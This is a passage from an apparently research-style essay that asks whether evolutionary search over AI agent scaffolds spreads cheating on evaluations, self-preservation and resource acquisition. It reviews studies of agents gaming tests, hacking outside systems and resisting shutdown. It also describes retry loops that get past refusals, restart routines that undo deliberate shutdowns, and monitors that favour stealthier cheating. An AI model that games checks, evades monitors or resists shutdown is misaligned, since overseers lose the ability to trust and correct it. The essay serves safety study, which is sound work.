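The evidence for evaluator manipulation is much stronger. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on hacking exercises in which they must find a hidden string of characters without breaking the rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) used an automated monitor to search the records of these tests for forbidden actions. Every model checked had attempted to cheat, although no prompt told it to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models were tested and that GPT-5.4's cheating rate was 14.1%. AISI found no clear relationship between cheating and capability, and suspects that the details of training matter more. In one exercise that a configuration error had made unsolvable, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

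A model can cheat often enough to make a measurement unreliable. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take humans. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. In some runs, the model packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often with this model than with any other public model it had tested in the same simple scaffold, and believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of tasks can also influence the rate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026)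 concerns an incident that went beyond inflated scores, in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company, Hugging Face.

*EvilGenie* (2025) recorded reward hacking, or exploiting the score, in all three commercial coding agents it covered. It was far more common on ambiguous problems but also occurred on unambiguous ones. Although the rate fell over time among Anthropic's reasoning models, the study could not rule out that the cheating had moved to harder tasks. That would fit the finding of *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) that leading coding agents tend to obtain the answers to hard problems instead of working them out, for example by retrieving the original fix from a project's version history.

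In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) criticise an earlier benchmark, ImpossibleBench, because an agent faced with contradictory tests may repair them openly and in good faith. Their tasks look solvable, and the context, such as a job interview or a competition, makes clear that the agent should do the work itself. The files contain a clue that points to the answer or to someone else's work. An agent is counted as cheating if it tries to use what the clue points to, but not if it only notices the clue.

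Across nine agents, the overall cheating rate ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. Explicit reminders to work honestly often reduced cheating but did not reliably prevent it. Agents that said they suspected an honesty test did not cheat less. Phan and colleagues combined hard tasks with planted temptations, so these rates probably overstate how often these agents cheat in everyday work.

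They also moved six models from their makers' scaffolds into a general-purpose one. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 went from cheating in 41.6% of cases to 96.6%, while GPT-6 Astra hardly changed on average (51.7% and 49.2%). So for at least one model, the scaffold greatly affects the rate of cheating before any search begins.

### What selection can do with a tendency that already exists

Selection requires differences of this kind. Suppose two scaffolds around the same model each solve 40% of tasks honestly. On the remaining tasks, the first cheats successfully 5% of the time and the second 50%, so their scores are 43% and 70%. If neither has children yet, the Darwin Gödel Machine's rule for choosing parents makes the second about 2.7 times as likely to be picked as the first. If its offspring inherit the tendency to cheat, it could become common within a few rounds.

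However, the model in this example cheated from the start, and selection only raised the frequency. An experiment that begins with such a model can support the claim that selection makes an existing tendency more frequent, but not the stronger claim that selection creates one. The bidding experiment described in a later section has this limitation, because its agents already deceived at a high rate before any selection.

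Testing the stronger claim requires a base model that lacks the behaviour being tested. The candidates below showed no cases of it, and the last column gives the 95% upper limit on the true rate.

| Models | Test | Cases | Rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shutdown during maths, clear instructions | 0 of 1,000 | 0.3% |
| o3, o4-mini | Shutdown during maths, clear instructions | 0 of 500 | 0.6% |
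| Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 | Office tasks, all conditions | 0 of 168 | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 | Office tasks, official route blocked | 0 of 21 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 | Attacks when starving in Sugarscape | 0 of 6 | 39% |

These results are only weak evidence that the models lack these tendencies, because they cover one scaffold and a narrow set of prompts. The results in the first two rows also depend on a sentence in the instructions, and both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown without it.

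No model comes close to lacking evaluator manipulation in every kind of task. Claude Opus 5.5 has the lowest overall rate in the comparison by Phan and colleagues and never cheated in five of their ten categories, but it cheated in 62% of the mathematical research tasks. Using an older model doesn't solve the problem either. GPT-5 never looked up the existing fix in the software engineering tasks, but it cheated every time it was asked to factor large numbers. A search over coding agents could still start from a model with no recorded cases of one particular cheat, such as looking up the fix, and watch only for that cheat.

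Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 look like the best available candidates for base models that lack tendencies toward self-preservation and resource acquisition. But the 21 runs with the official route blocked, the condition in which the other models took the shortcut most often, are far too few to establish this. About 300 runs of each model in that condition, with no shortcuts taken, would bring the upper limit on its shortcut rate down to 1%.

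## Why might selection favour tendencies that nobody asked for?

Even if a base model neither protects itself nor acquires more resources than its job needs, and the search scores agents only on the bugs they fix, evolutionary theory gives a reason to expect side effects. Selection favours any inherited trait that correlates with success, including traits that nobody measured. But the theory also gives conditions under which side effects should not appear, and some ordinary searches probably meet them.

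### The Price equation

In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation for how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Let $z$ be the value of the trait in one variant, say 1 if the agent backs up its own program and 0 if it doesn't. Let $w$ be the variant's fitness, here the number of members it contributes to the next generation, and let $\Delta z$ be the average value among its offspring minus its own value. A bar marks a population average, and E is an average over all the parents. Then

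$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

The covariance term measures selection. It is positive if variants with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring, whatever the reason. The other term, called the transmission term, measures how the trait changes between parent and child, with more weight on parents that have more children. For scaffolds, this is what the mutation operator adds or removes by itself.

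Suppose 20% of the variants make backups, and these leave 1.2 offspring for every one left by the others. Mean fitness is then 1.04 and the covariance is 0.032, so the selection term is about 0.031. With perfect inheritance, the share of variants that make backups rises to 23.1%. Suppose also that the model writing the edits adds backup code to 10% of the children whose parents had none, and drops it from 5% of the children whose parents had it. The transmission term is then 0.065, more than twice the selection term, and the share reaches 29.6%. In a neutral control, the edits alone would have raised it to 27%. Selection favours backups in this example, but most of the increase comes from the model's edits.

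The equation holds for any population as a matter of arithmetic, so it makes no predictions without values for the covariance and the transmission bias. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) applies it to a model in which people set each program's fitness, by deciding how much computing power its descendants get, but don't control which descendants it proposes. If every program proposes a successor slightly worse than itself, average fitness can fall indefinitely, however strictly people select.

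If no variant makes backups, $z$ is zero for every variant, so the covariance is zero too. Selection can't make backups more common until the mutation operator produces a variant that makes them. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) simulate reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights instead of its scaffold but follows the same equation. They gave a simple program 512 prompts with 16 possible responses each and rewarded it for the quality of its responses. A trait that the reward ignored became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative. They note that if none of the responses has the trait, its frequency can't change.

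### From one variant in a thousand

Once a trait exists, a modest advantage can make it common. Suppose that one variant in 1,000 has the trait, that the population is very large, and that variants with the trait leave 20% more offspring than those without it. The odds (the ratio of variants with the trait to variants without it) start at 1 to 999, and each generation multiplies them by 1.2. After 40 generations they are about 1.47 to 1, so roughly 60% of the population has the trait. If variants with the trait left 5% fewer offspring instead, only about one variant in 7,800 would have it after 40 generations.

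| Generations | 20% advantage | 20% advantage, 5% of carriers' children lose the trait | 5% disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 3.7% | 1.3% | 0.04% |
| 40 | 60% | 15% | 0.01% |
| 60 | 98% | 55% | 0.005% |

For the first twenty generations, someone who inspected a handful of agents would probably find none with the trait. The middle column shows how much the trait's spread depends on faithful copying. If more than about 17% of the carriers' children lost the trait, a 20% advantage would not be enough to spread it.

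A 20% advantage can come from a small difference in score. Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's rule for choosing parents, an agent that solves 22% of its tasks gets a weight 21% higher than one that solves 20%, if both have equally many working children. On 60 tasks, that is a difference of about one task. The same gain matters less at higher scores, and moving from 50% to 52% raises the weight by about 10%. The rule also lowers an agent's weight as it gains working children, which slows the spread of a successful line. Because several agents in the archive take turns as parents, 80 rounds that add one agent each amount to far fewer than 80 generations.

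These populations are also small, and chance matters much more in them. If a trait occurs in one variant per thousand, a starting population of 20 lacks it 98% of the time. Suppose a single copy does turn up. The population geneticist Motoo Kimura derived an approximation for the probability $u$ that its descendants eventually take over a population of $N$ variants:

$$u = \frac{1 - e^{-2s}}{1 - e^{-2Ns}}$$

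Here $s$ is the relative advantage, and the whole population is replaced each generation. With $s = 0.2$ and a population of $N = 20$, the chance that the trait takes over is about 0.33. Despite its substantial advantage, the trait disappears about two times out of three, usually because the first carrier or its few children leave no offspring. In the same population, a trait with no effect takes over one time in 20, and one with a 5% disadvantage takes over about one time in 60. In a population of 1,000, the chance for the disadvantaged trait would be practically zero.

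The mutation operator can also reintroduce the trait later. If it does so in one child per thousand, a search with 20 children in each of 40 generations has about a 55% chance of producing the trait at least once. The chance of producing a copy whose descendants would eventually take over is only about 23%, and some of those copies would appear too late to finish spreading. A laboratory that runs one search will most likely not see the trait spread. If a hundred laboratories run similar searches, some probably will, and the one that publishes a striking result may not know how many others did not see it.

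### Traits that come along with others

So far the trait itself has been useful. It can also spread because something else is useful and the two go together. Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold gave the standard treatment of such correlated traits in 1983:

$$\Delta \bar{\mathbf z} = \mathbf G \boldsymbol\beta$$

The vector $\Delta\bar{\mathbf z}$ contains the change in each trait's mean over one generation. Each entry of $\boldsymbol\beta$ is the direct effect of one trait on relative fitness, with the other traits held constant. The matrix $\mathbf G$ has the heritable variance of each trait on its diagonal and the heritable covariances between traits elsewhere.

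Take two traits of a coding agent. One is persistence, measured by the number of attempts before the agent gives up. The other is the number of access keys that it opens per job without needing them. Suppose persistence raises fitness and the keys do nothing for it, but prompts that make an agent persistent also tend to make it look around for keys. With invented but plausible numbers,

$$\begin{pmatrix} \Delta \bar z_1 \\ \Delta \bar z_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 \\ 0.06 \end{pmatrix}$$

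With each generation, the average agent makes 0.2 more attempts per task and opens 0.06 more keys per job. If nothing else changes, after ten generations these increases reach two attempts and 0.6 keys, although opening keys never helped any agent.

Suppose the researchers notice this and subtract points for needless keys, so that the second entry of $\boldsymbol\beta$ becomes −0.05. The number of keys still rises by $0.3 \times 0.2 - 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.035$ per generation. Stopping the rise takes a penalty of 0.12, but persistence then improves about 18% more slowly than before, which gives a search team in a hurry a reason to keep the penalty small. Selection can therefore favour a tendency overall even when the score penalises it.

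The equation assumes that many small inherited effects add up and that mutation has no direction. Neither assumption fits scaffolds well, because one edit can change a lot and the editor usually aims at a higher score. The calculation is therefore more useful for predicting one generation ahead than forty.

Two traits of a scaffold can go together for two reasons. First, one phrase, such as "do whatever it takes", may affect both. This link depends on how the base model responds to the phrase, so it lasts as long as the model and the phrase do. Second, two unrelated edits may happen to sit in the same successful program, and each child inherits both because the search copies whole programs. This link breaks once a descendant loses one of the edits and does just as well. It should break sooner in a system like Group-Evolving Agents, where single techniques also pass between lineages. The clearest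 measured example of correlated traits in scaffolds is the link between accuracy and token use that Pilgrim and colleagues found in arithmetic agents.

Soubki and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on multiple-choice arithmetic in which the user suggested an answer. They rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. They classify this as hitchhiking, since the reward had no term for agreement with the user. But agreement was probably selected directly, with a positive entry of its own in Lande and Arnold's $\boldsymbol\beta$, because taking a suggestion that is right half the time is a good way for a model that is weak at arithmetic to earn the reward. Nobody asked for the trait under either explanation, but the remedy depends on which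 is correct. If agreement was selected directly, more accurate suggestions in training would make the problem worse, and a few deliberately misleading ones might solve it.

### When each tendency would pay

Selection favours a tendency when agent designs with more of it tend to have higher fitness. The sign of this correlation differs between self-preservation, resource acquisition and evaluator manipulation.

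The covariance between self-preservation and number of children is probably close to zero in a search like the Darwin Gödel Machine. The system stores each agent's code outside the agent's reach and starts a fresh copy for every test. An agent that hides a second copy of itself fixes no more bugs and so gets no more children. If the copying uses time or tokens, the covariance is slightly negative, and it becomes strongly negative if researchers delete any agent they catch copying itself.

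Selection can favour such tendencies when an agent's own actions affect whether it continues to exist. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) imagines two AIs, one that is easy to switch off and another so embedded in a company's daily operations that switching it off would be inconvenient. The company will probably keep the second one longer. The AI doesn't have to resist shutdown, because its users' dependence on it has the same effect.

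An ordinary search could also favour self-preservation less directly, through the survival of an agent's descendants. The Darwin Gödel Machine discarded nearly half of its new variants because they could no longer edit code. If a scaffold saved its own program before each self-modification and restored it when the new version failed to run, nearly all its children would survive, although many would be plain copies of the parent. It would score no better, and the penalty for having many children would offset part of the gain, but bad edits would be much less likely to wipe out its line. Harris shows that long-run success in his model depends on how fast a whole line of descent grows, not only on the fitness of one program. He also describes a result from biology called "survival of the flattest", in which a moderately fit type whose mutants still do fairly well can outcompete a fitter type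 whose mutants mostly fail, if mutation rates are high.

Most programmers would consider saving and restoring good practice, but it would count as self-preservation if the same code also undid changes people made on purpose. A search that tests only whether the program still runs would not distinguish the two cases.

Selection favours resource acquisition whenever extra resources raise the score and the search doesn't penalise their use. Suppose an agent solves a task 20% of the time, can recognise a correct solution, and finds a way to start more attempts than it was allotted. If the attempts are independent, at least one succeeds 36% of the time with two attempts, 49% with three and 59% with four. If the search subtracts the equivalent of 10 percentage points per attempt, selection would favour making four attempts but not a fifth, because the fourth adds just over 10 points and the fifth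 adds only 8. For jobs that one attempt nearly always solves, such as correcting a spelling mistake, the covariance between taking extra resources and the score is zero or negative. Even so, an agent may search for passwords during such jobs if the prompt line that causes the search also helps it with harder ones.

With evaluator manipulation, the link to fitness is built in. In a search where the score decides who reproduces, any successful manipulation raises fitness directly, whereas extra resources help only if the agent turns them into solved tasks. The covariance is zero if the tests have no flaw within the agents' reach. It can be negative if monitoring is good enough. Suppose undetected cheating multiplies the number of offspring by $1 + g$, and monitoring removes a share $d$ of the cheating variants before they reproduce. Cheating spreads if

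$$(1 - d)(1 + g) > 1$$

If cheating gives a variant 20% more offspring, catching more than one cheating variant in six is enough to reverse its spread. In the earlier example, where a cheating agent was 2.7 times as likely to become a parent, the detection rate must exceed 63%. Monitoring also creates selection among the cheaters, because variants whose methods are harder to detect lose fewer offspring. A fall in detected cases could therefore mean either that cheating has become rare or that the monitor has removed only the kind it can detect.

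Harris proves that, in his model, evolution selects for both ability and deception if deceiving human evaluators adds to a program's fitness on top of its real ability. He suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task. This would remove flattery as a way to gain fitness, but it wouldn't remove exploits like those coding agents find in automated tests, which are also objective.

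### How this differs from instrumental convergence

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) made a different argument for the same three tendencies, known as instrumental convergence. They argued that a capable agent will pursue certain intermediate aims whatever its final goal is. Freestone, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to manage someone's diary. The AI can't manage the diary after a shutdown, so it has a reason to prevent one. It also has reasons to secure the electricity it needs and to prevent anyone from giving it a different goal. The same reasoning applies to other goals, so Omohundro expected a strong drive towards self-preservation in any AI unless its makers had explicitly built it otherwise.

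The argument concerns a single agent that reasons about how to achieve its goals. The agent must be able to predict the consequences of being shut down, and those consequences must affect at least one of its goals. The argument doesn't require a population or inheritance, so it could apply to the first agent of its kind.

Selection requires a population with inherited differences, but it doesn't require reasoning. For example, a start-up script that makes backup copies can spread only because earlier programs that had it survived more often.

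The two arguments can therefore lead to opposite predictions about the same system. Suppose an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine works out during a task that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing. It has an instrumental reason to avoid the shutdown. But if shutdowns never occur during scoring, avoiding them has no effect on the number of its children, so selection neither favours nor discourages the behaviour. Selection can also favour a behaviour that the agent has no instrumental reason for. Hendrycks gives the example of AIs that plead with people not to turn them off. Some people will keep such an AI running, so the habit can spread even if it serves none of the AI's goals. He uses the term "fitness convergence" for traits that selection tends to produce in many different lineages, as distinct from instrumental convergence.

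Freestone thinks that instrumental convergence is backwards, and that self-perpetuation comes before all other goals. On this view, a system that fails to keep itself going disappears before it can achieve anything, so other goals exist because they served self-perpetuation. Freestone concludes that we are safe as long as the tasks we give AIs have no connection with their own survival and reproduction. An evolutionary search breaks this condition by design, since task scores decide which agents reproduce. However, because selection depends on those scores, it mainly rewards skill at the tasks, and a coding agent gains nothing from perpetuating itself by means that don't affect its score.

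The two mechanisms can combine. Even without selection, a base model may sometimes reason its way to avoiding shutdown. If some prompts bring out this reasoning more often, and agents with those prompts score better, selection can spread the prompts.

### Hendrycks on selfish AI

Hendrycks applies the theory to AI development as a whole, arguing from two premises. First, natural selection may become a dominant force in that development, because companies and armed forces under competitive pressure will keep the agents that work best and copy their rivals' successes. Second, natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others. Such behaviour requires no intent. If both premises hold, the most influential future agents will probably have little regard for human interests, even if many developers build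 well-behaved ones.

In one of his illustrations, an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than an agent told never to break it. The laxer agent may seldom use the extra options, but if they are sometimes profitable, it will do better and its owners' competitors will copy it. This is another covariance argument, and it works if the extra profit exceeds the losses from being caught, which depends on the police and the courts at least as much as on AI.

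The three tendencies don't follow from the conclusion, even if one accepts it. Hendrycks himself writes in an appendix that selfishness need not entail self-preservation or power-seeking. A worker bee that stings an intruder dies, but it protects relatives that carry the same genes. An agent that hoards resources may leave fewer descendants than one that uses them to produce offspring. This is especially true of scaffolds. If the archive holds a scaffold's code, the scaffold survives when a running copy is deleted, and a variant that sacrificed its running copies for a better score would spread.

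*The Selfish Machine* (2025), by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, is the main reply. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but call these a minimum that processes very unlike natural selection in the wild can also meet. AI designers look ahead, make large changes at once and borrow ideas across lineages. They argue that AI is better compared to domestic animals, which breeders chose partly for docility. In their view, competition between companies does not change this, because the companies still choose what to build with their customers in mind. But they agree with Hendrycks about AIs that reproduce without human supervision. So they think the outcome depends on who controls the copying, a point Boudry repeats in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026).

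Hendrycks partly anticipates this reply. He argues that a company that must match its rivals has little real choice, so when people pick the most competitive AI, the result is effectively natural selection. That may be true of markets, but in a search over scaffolds, researchers write the scoring rule and control every copy, so the comparison with breeding seems clearly better.

Breeders control only the traits they pay attention to, so breeding offers less reassurance than it may seem to. Soubki and colleagues quote Darwin's remark that a person who keeps selecting one peculiarity will almost certainly modify other parts unintentionally. Selection for docility would tend to produce docile AIs, as Boudry and Friederich rightly say, but the searches described so far select for solved programming tasks. How docility varies with success at those tasks is an empirical question.

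*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further than Boudry and Friederich in arguing that selection pushes AI away from selfishness. People select AIs for usefulness, so selection should produce submissive, sycophantic systems with no wish to dominate anyone. In Price equation terms, domineering behaviour covaries negatively with fitness. This is plausible for products that people can easily abandon. However, few users ask for sycophancy, and flattering a human or language-model evaluator is a way to manipulate the evaluation. Hendrycks also lists merely appearing useful among the traits that selection could favour.

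Behaviour that helps humans can also spread without anyone deliberately selecting for it. In the mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), natural selection can favour a mixture of human-aligned and self-directed behaviour, because the mixture grows faster in the long run than either alone. Like Hendrycks's argument, the model does not require the AIs to think about human welfare.

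The philosophers Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao state their objection in the title of their 2026 *Philosophy of Science* article, "Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous". Pilgrim and colleagues also cite them among those who warn that AI could evolve in uncontrolled ways. Hendrycks's definition of selfishness gives some reason to separate it from danger. It counts an AI as selfish if it automates a job and leaves people out of work, even if the AI has no concept of a human. Under a definition this wide, nearly any trait that spreads and hurts someone is selfish, so calling a trait selfish does little to help predict whether it will spread. Boudry and Friederich make a similar point about domestic animals, which are tame even though their genes are "selfish" in the technical sense.

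Harm can also come from traits that are not selfish in any ordinary sense. For example, a coding agent might skip a slow security check to finish more tasks within the time limit, without acquiring resources for itself or resisting shutdown. Its scaffold would still spread through any search whose tests don't cover security.

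## Does a fixed base model limit what selection can produce?

Selection can spread a tendency only if some variant shows it. When every agent contains the same language model, there are good reasons to doubt that any variant will show a tendency the model lacks. Selection only filters the variants that the mutation operator produces. A scaffold brings out what a model can already do, but it's hard to see how a few files of Python could give the model new motives. The agent can't take any consequential step without the model, which may refuse. The model's abilities also limit what the agent can do, as Zhang and colleagues say of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

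Refuting one of these arguments does not refute the others. The argument about abilities is probably the soundest, but it matters least for simple tendencies. For example, making a backup copy takes a single shell command, which any current model can write.

### Selection as a filter

If selection is only a filter, asking a model for many separate scaffolds and keeping the best should work about as well as evolving them. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested this in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. Each method had to design a scaffold to help GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, answer questions from an American mathematics competition. ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary search system, evaluated about 60 scaffolds, and independent sampling evaluated 50. After retesting the winners ten times, Gideoni and colleagues estimated a 0.49 probability that the evolved scaffold would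 beat the sampled one. Both scaffolds did worse than a majority vote over several answers.

Noise explains much of this result. Each scaffold's score came from only about 100 answers, so the top scorer was often the luckiest. When the researchers retested the most promising sampled scaffolds more thoroughly, they found a better one. The experiment therefore shows that selecting on a noisy score adds little, but it doesn't rule out larger gains from selecting on a more reliable score. But noise also weakens selection for side effects. If an agent's true success rate is 40%, its score on 60 tasks has a standard error of 6.3 percentage points, so chance will often outweigh the advantage of a trait that helps the agent complete one extra task.

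More broadly, researchers still disagree about whether evolutionary search outperforms simpler methods. According to *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), independent sampling can often match evolution with a fraction of the tokens. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that the simple baselines of Gideoni and colleagues do worse than evolution in the three domains it covers, but it recommends another simple method in place of evolution.

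### The arithmetic of cumulative selection

The filter argument is incomplete because selection also determines which programs the mutation operator edits. Suppose a behaviour needs five changes to the scaffold, and each has a 1% chance of appearing in any new variant. About one variant in ten billion will have all five appear together. But if the search keeps each change as it appears and builds the next variants on it, it needs about 100 variants per change, or 500 in total, when the changes must come in a fixed order. If they can come in any order, it needs about 230 on average. The mutation operator is the same in both cases, but when the search keeps earlier changes, the operator makes the last change to a program that already has the other four.

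A real run may be much shorter than 500 variants. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80, so the outcome depends heavily on how likely each change is:

| Chance of each change per variant | All five in one variant | Average number of variants, keeping every step | Chance of all five within 80 variants, keeping every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 10 billion | 500 | 0.13% |
| 5% | 1 in 3.2 million | 100 | 37% |
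| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 50 | 91% |

For changes that a programmer would think of, 10% may be more realistic than 1%, because a language model makes informed guesses. But its edits take a lot of compute. *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators* (2026) reports that modern systems often work with populations of dozens or low hundreds, whereas older genetic algorithms could run millions of evaluations because each took little compute.

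The advantage disappears if only the fifth change raises the score, because selection then doesn't favor variants with the first four. An archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's would keep such variants, but they would be no more likely to be chosen as parents than the other programs in it, so the next change would usually be made to a program without the earlier ones. In any one line of descent five edits long, the chance of getting all five is back to one in ten billion. Even a helpful step may be lost if its benefit is small compared with the noise in the score.

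A search can run for many iterations and accumulate only a few edits. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs of 100 iterations each, which evolved programs for mathematical problems and programming contests rather than agents. The best program was typically six edits away from the starting program in mathematics and four in the contests. About 30% of the lines that the models added were identical to lines that the same lineage had deleted earlier. Much of the later progress in mathematics came from adjusting numbers. When Pelleriti and colleagues took 15 programs from the middle of runs and automatically tuned only their constants, 13 matched or beat the run's final result. If searches over agents behave similarly, they could easily produce a tendency that needs one or two edits, but one that needs five coordinated edits would be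 near their limit.

Pelleriti and colleagues also reran each prompt that had produced one of 36 record-setting programs ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but a typical replay reached 76% of the original score. This suggests that once the search supplies a good parent program and context, the model can make a comparable step more than once. *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (2026) argues that a search that only extends a model's own answers may stay within a narrow range of candidates, and that combining parts of different answers may let it reach candidates outside that range.

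So selection can reach programs that the operator would almost never write from scratch. But it can't reach a program that requires an edit the operator is very unlikely to make from any parent the search can provide.

### Elicitation and motives

When a change of prompt sharply raises an agent's score, it may be reasonable to conclude that scaffolds bring out abilities rather than create them. In *ReCreate* (2026), for example, one base model worked on the same set of software issues in five human-designed scaffolds. The model solved 147 issues in the best scaffold, 184 across all five combined, and only 52 in every one. Much of what looked like a limitation of the model was therefore a limitation of one scaffold. Some of the spread is probably luck, since five runs of a single scaffold would also solve somewhat different issues. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) argues that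 new guidance and control can help a fixed model, even without new facts about the task or new general-purpose tools, because an agent may not reliably use the useful information and tools it already has.

By the same reasoning, if an evolved agent starts asking for permissions it doesn't need, the inclination seems to have come from the model, but a test of the model alone may not reveal it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise a large family of benchmarks that ask a bare model how it would act and treat the answers as evidence about agents that contain it. In one of their illustrations, a questionnaire tells the model that a new version will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself, which it is told it could do. An agent at work would have to learn of the replacement from one email,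 among chat messages about lunch and a fire safety policy, and nobody would ask it the question. It would also have different actions available and would see the results of each one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young conclude that the answers are unlikely to represent the agent's behaviour, but call their evidence preliminary and the question empirically open.

A scaffold can also supply an aim directly. If an evolved prompt contains an instruction to keep a service running whatever happens, the model has a new reason to avoid a shutdown. A defender of the elicitation view can reply that the model was already disposed to follow instructions, but that would mean the model already "has" every tendency it could be instructed to show. The claim that scaffolds add no motives would then rule out very little.

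The claim also has limited force because an instrumental tendency is a pattern of behaviour and doesn't require a motive. Ren and colleagues describe the scaffold as a controller that constructs the model's context, selects actions and enforces constraints. A controller can keep an agent running whether or not the model has a motive to do so.

### Can the model simply refuse?

Refusals look like a firmer barrier. Developers train assistant models to decline harmful requests, and the effects of that training stay in the weights however much the search rewrites the scaffold. Few people seem to have defended this argument in print, but it's a good one where it applies. If a model refuses to disable a monitor under every prompt, evolving its prompt won't make it do so. But refusals protect against a tendency only if they are reliable, the model recognises what it's being asked to do, and the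 harmful act is requested in at least one call to the model.

Reliability matters because a program can ask again. Suppose a model gives a particular response 1% of the time and declines otherwise. If a loop samples up to 200 times and stops when it gets the response, the chance that it succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{200} \approx 0.87$$

Each call is as likely to refuse as before, but the agent shows the behaviour in 87% of its jobs.

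The loop doesn't have to be designed to find that response. Coding agents often retry until the tests pass. On a task that the model can't solve honestly, where 1% of its attempts exploit a flaw in the tests, the agent will again end with an exploit about 87% of the time. If half of all attempts solve the task honestly instead, the loop usually stops after one or two attempts, and only about 2% of its successes are exploits. Retrying therefore amplifies cheating mainly on tasks that are too hard for the model. The retry code that evolved in the Darwin Gödel Machine allowed only three retries, so a response with a 1% chance per attempt would appear about 4% of the time.

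This arithmetic assumes that attempts are independent. If 1% of jobs always produce the response and the rest never do, resampling a job changes nothing. Jones and colleagues found that elicitation probabilities vary a lot between queries, so a real loop would probably gain less than the formula predicts. A loop that rewords the request each time might gain more than one that repeats it. Some workflows can also reduce refusals by combining several answers, as an ensemble discussed in a later section did.

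The danger is hard to recognize because it may lie in a combination of harmless parts. In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept Qwen3-32B fixed and used existing methods to evolve its memory, prompts, skills and tools. In their illustration, one update adds a user called Bob to a group that may access bank accounts, and another adds a bank account to the agent's memory. Each update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the account.

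Zhang, Liu and colleagues then looked for real cases by testing pairs of updates on three safety benchmarks. They considered only pairs in which the original agent was safe and each update alone kept it safe and useful. When combined, 22 of 157 pairs produced a violation on the first benchmark, 2 of 11 on the second and 19 of 1,243 on the third. They also found 18 violations that needed three updates, where every smaller combination was safe. Chance variation between runs could explain some of the cases on the third benchmark, where the rate was only 1.5%, although they also checked the agents' tool calls for evidence that the combination was responsible. Nobody had designed the updates to cause harm. These were general safety violations rather than instrumental tendencies, but the refusal argument has the same weakness in both cases.

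Two theoretical papers show that testing each part more carefully can't rule out unsafe behavior when the parts are combined. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone, if it requires something from each. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs two agents that are each safe on every possible input but unsafe as a pair. Both proofs show that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

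Finally, an agent can do some things without calling the model. For example, a routine might check once a minute whether the agent is running and restart it if it isn't. This routine could spread in an ordinary search because agents sometimes crash during tests, and an agent that restarts finishes more tasks. Unless the routine distinguishes a crash from a deliberate shutdown, it will also restart an agent that a person has switched off. The restart doesn't call the model, so the agent persists without the model expressing a preference for persisting or having a chance to refuse.

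Such routines are ordinary parts of agents. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) lists hooks that run fixed code around the model and "continuation patterns" that keep an agent at work. It also counts the rules for choosing between models as part of the scaffold. An agent that can choose between models could send a refused request to a different one, though its base model would then no longer be fixed.

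### How far the model caps ability

Zhang and colleagues write that the Darwin Gödel Machine is "inherently limited by the capabilities of the underlying FM" (foundation model, the language model inside the agent). Comparisons between agents mostly support this. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), GPT-4o's published scores on coding tasks range from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 in one scaffold made a larger difference, raising the score from 49.0% to 73.2%. With Claude Opus 4.5, a scaffold of about 100 lines scored 76.8%, close to the 77.6% of a far more elaborate one. *Harness Engineering* (2026) hypothesizes that, for a fixed model and set of tasks, success rises with the complexity of the scaffold but with diminishing returns. Nobody has properly tested this.

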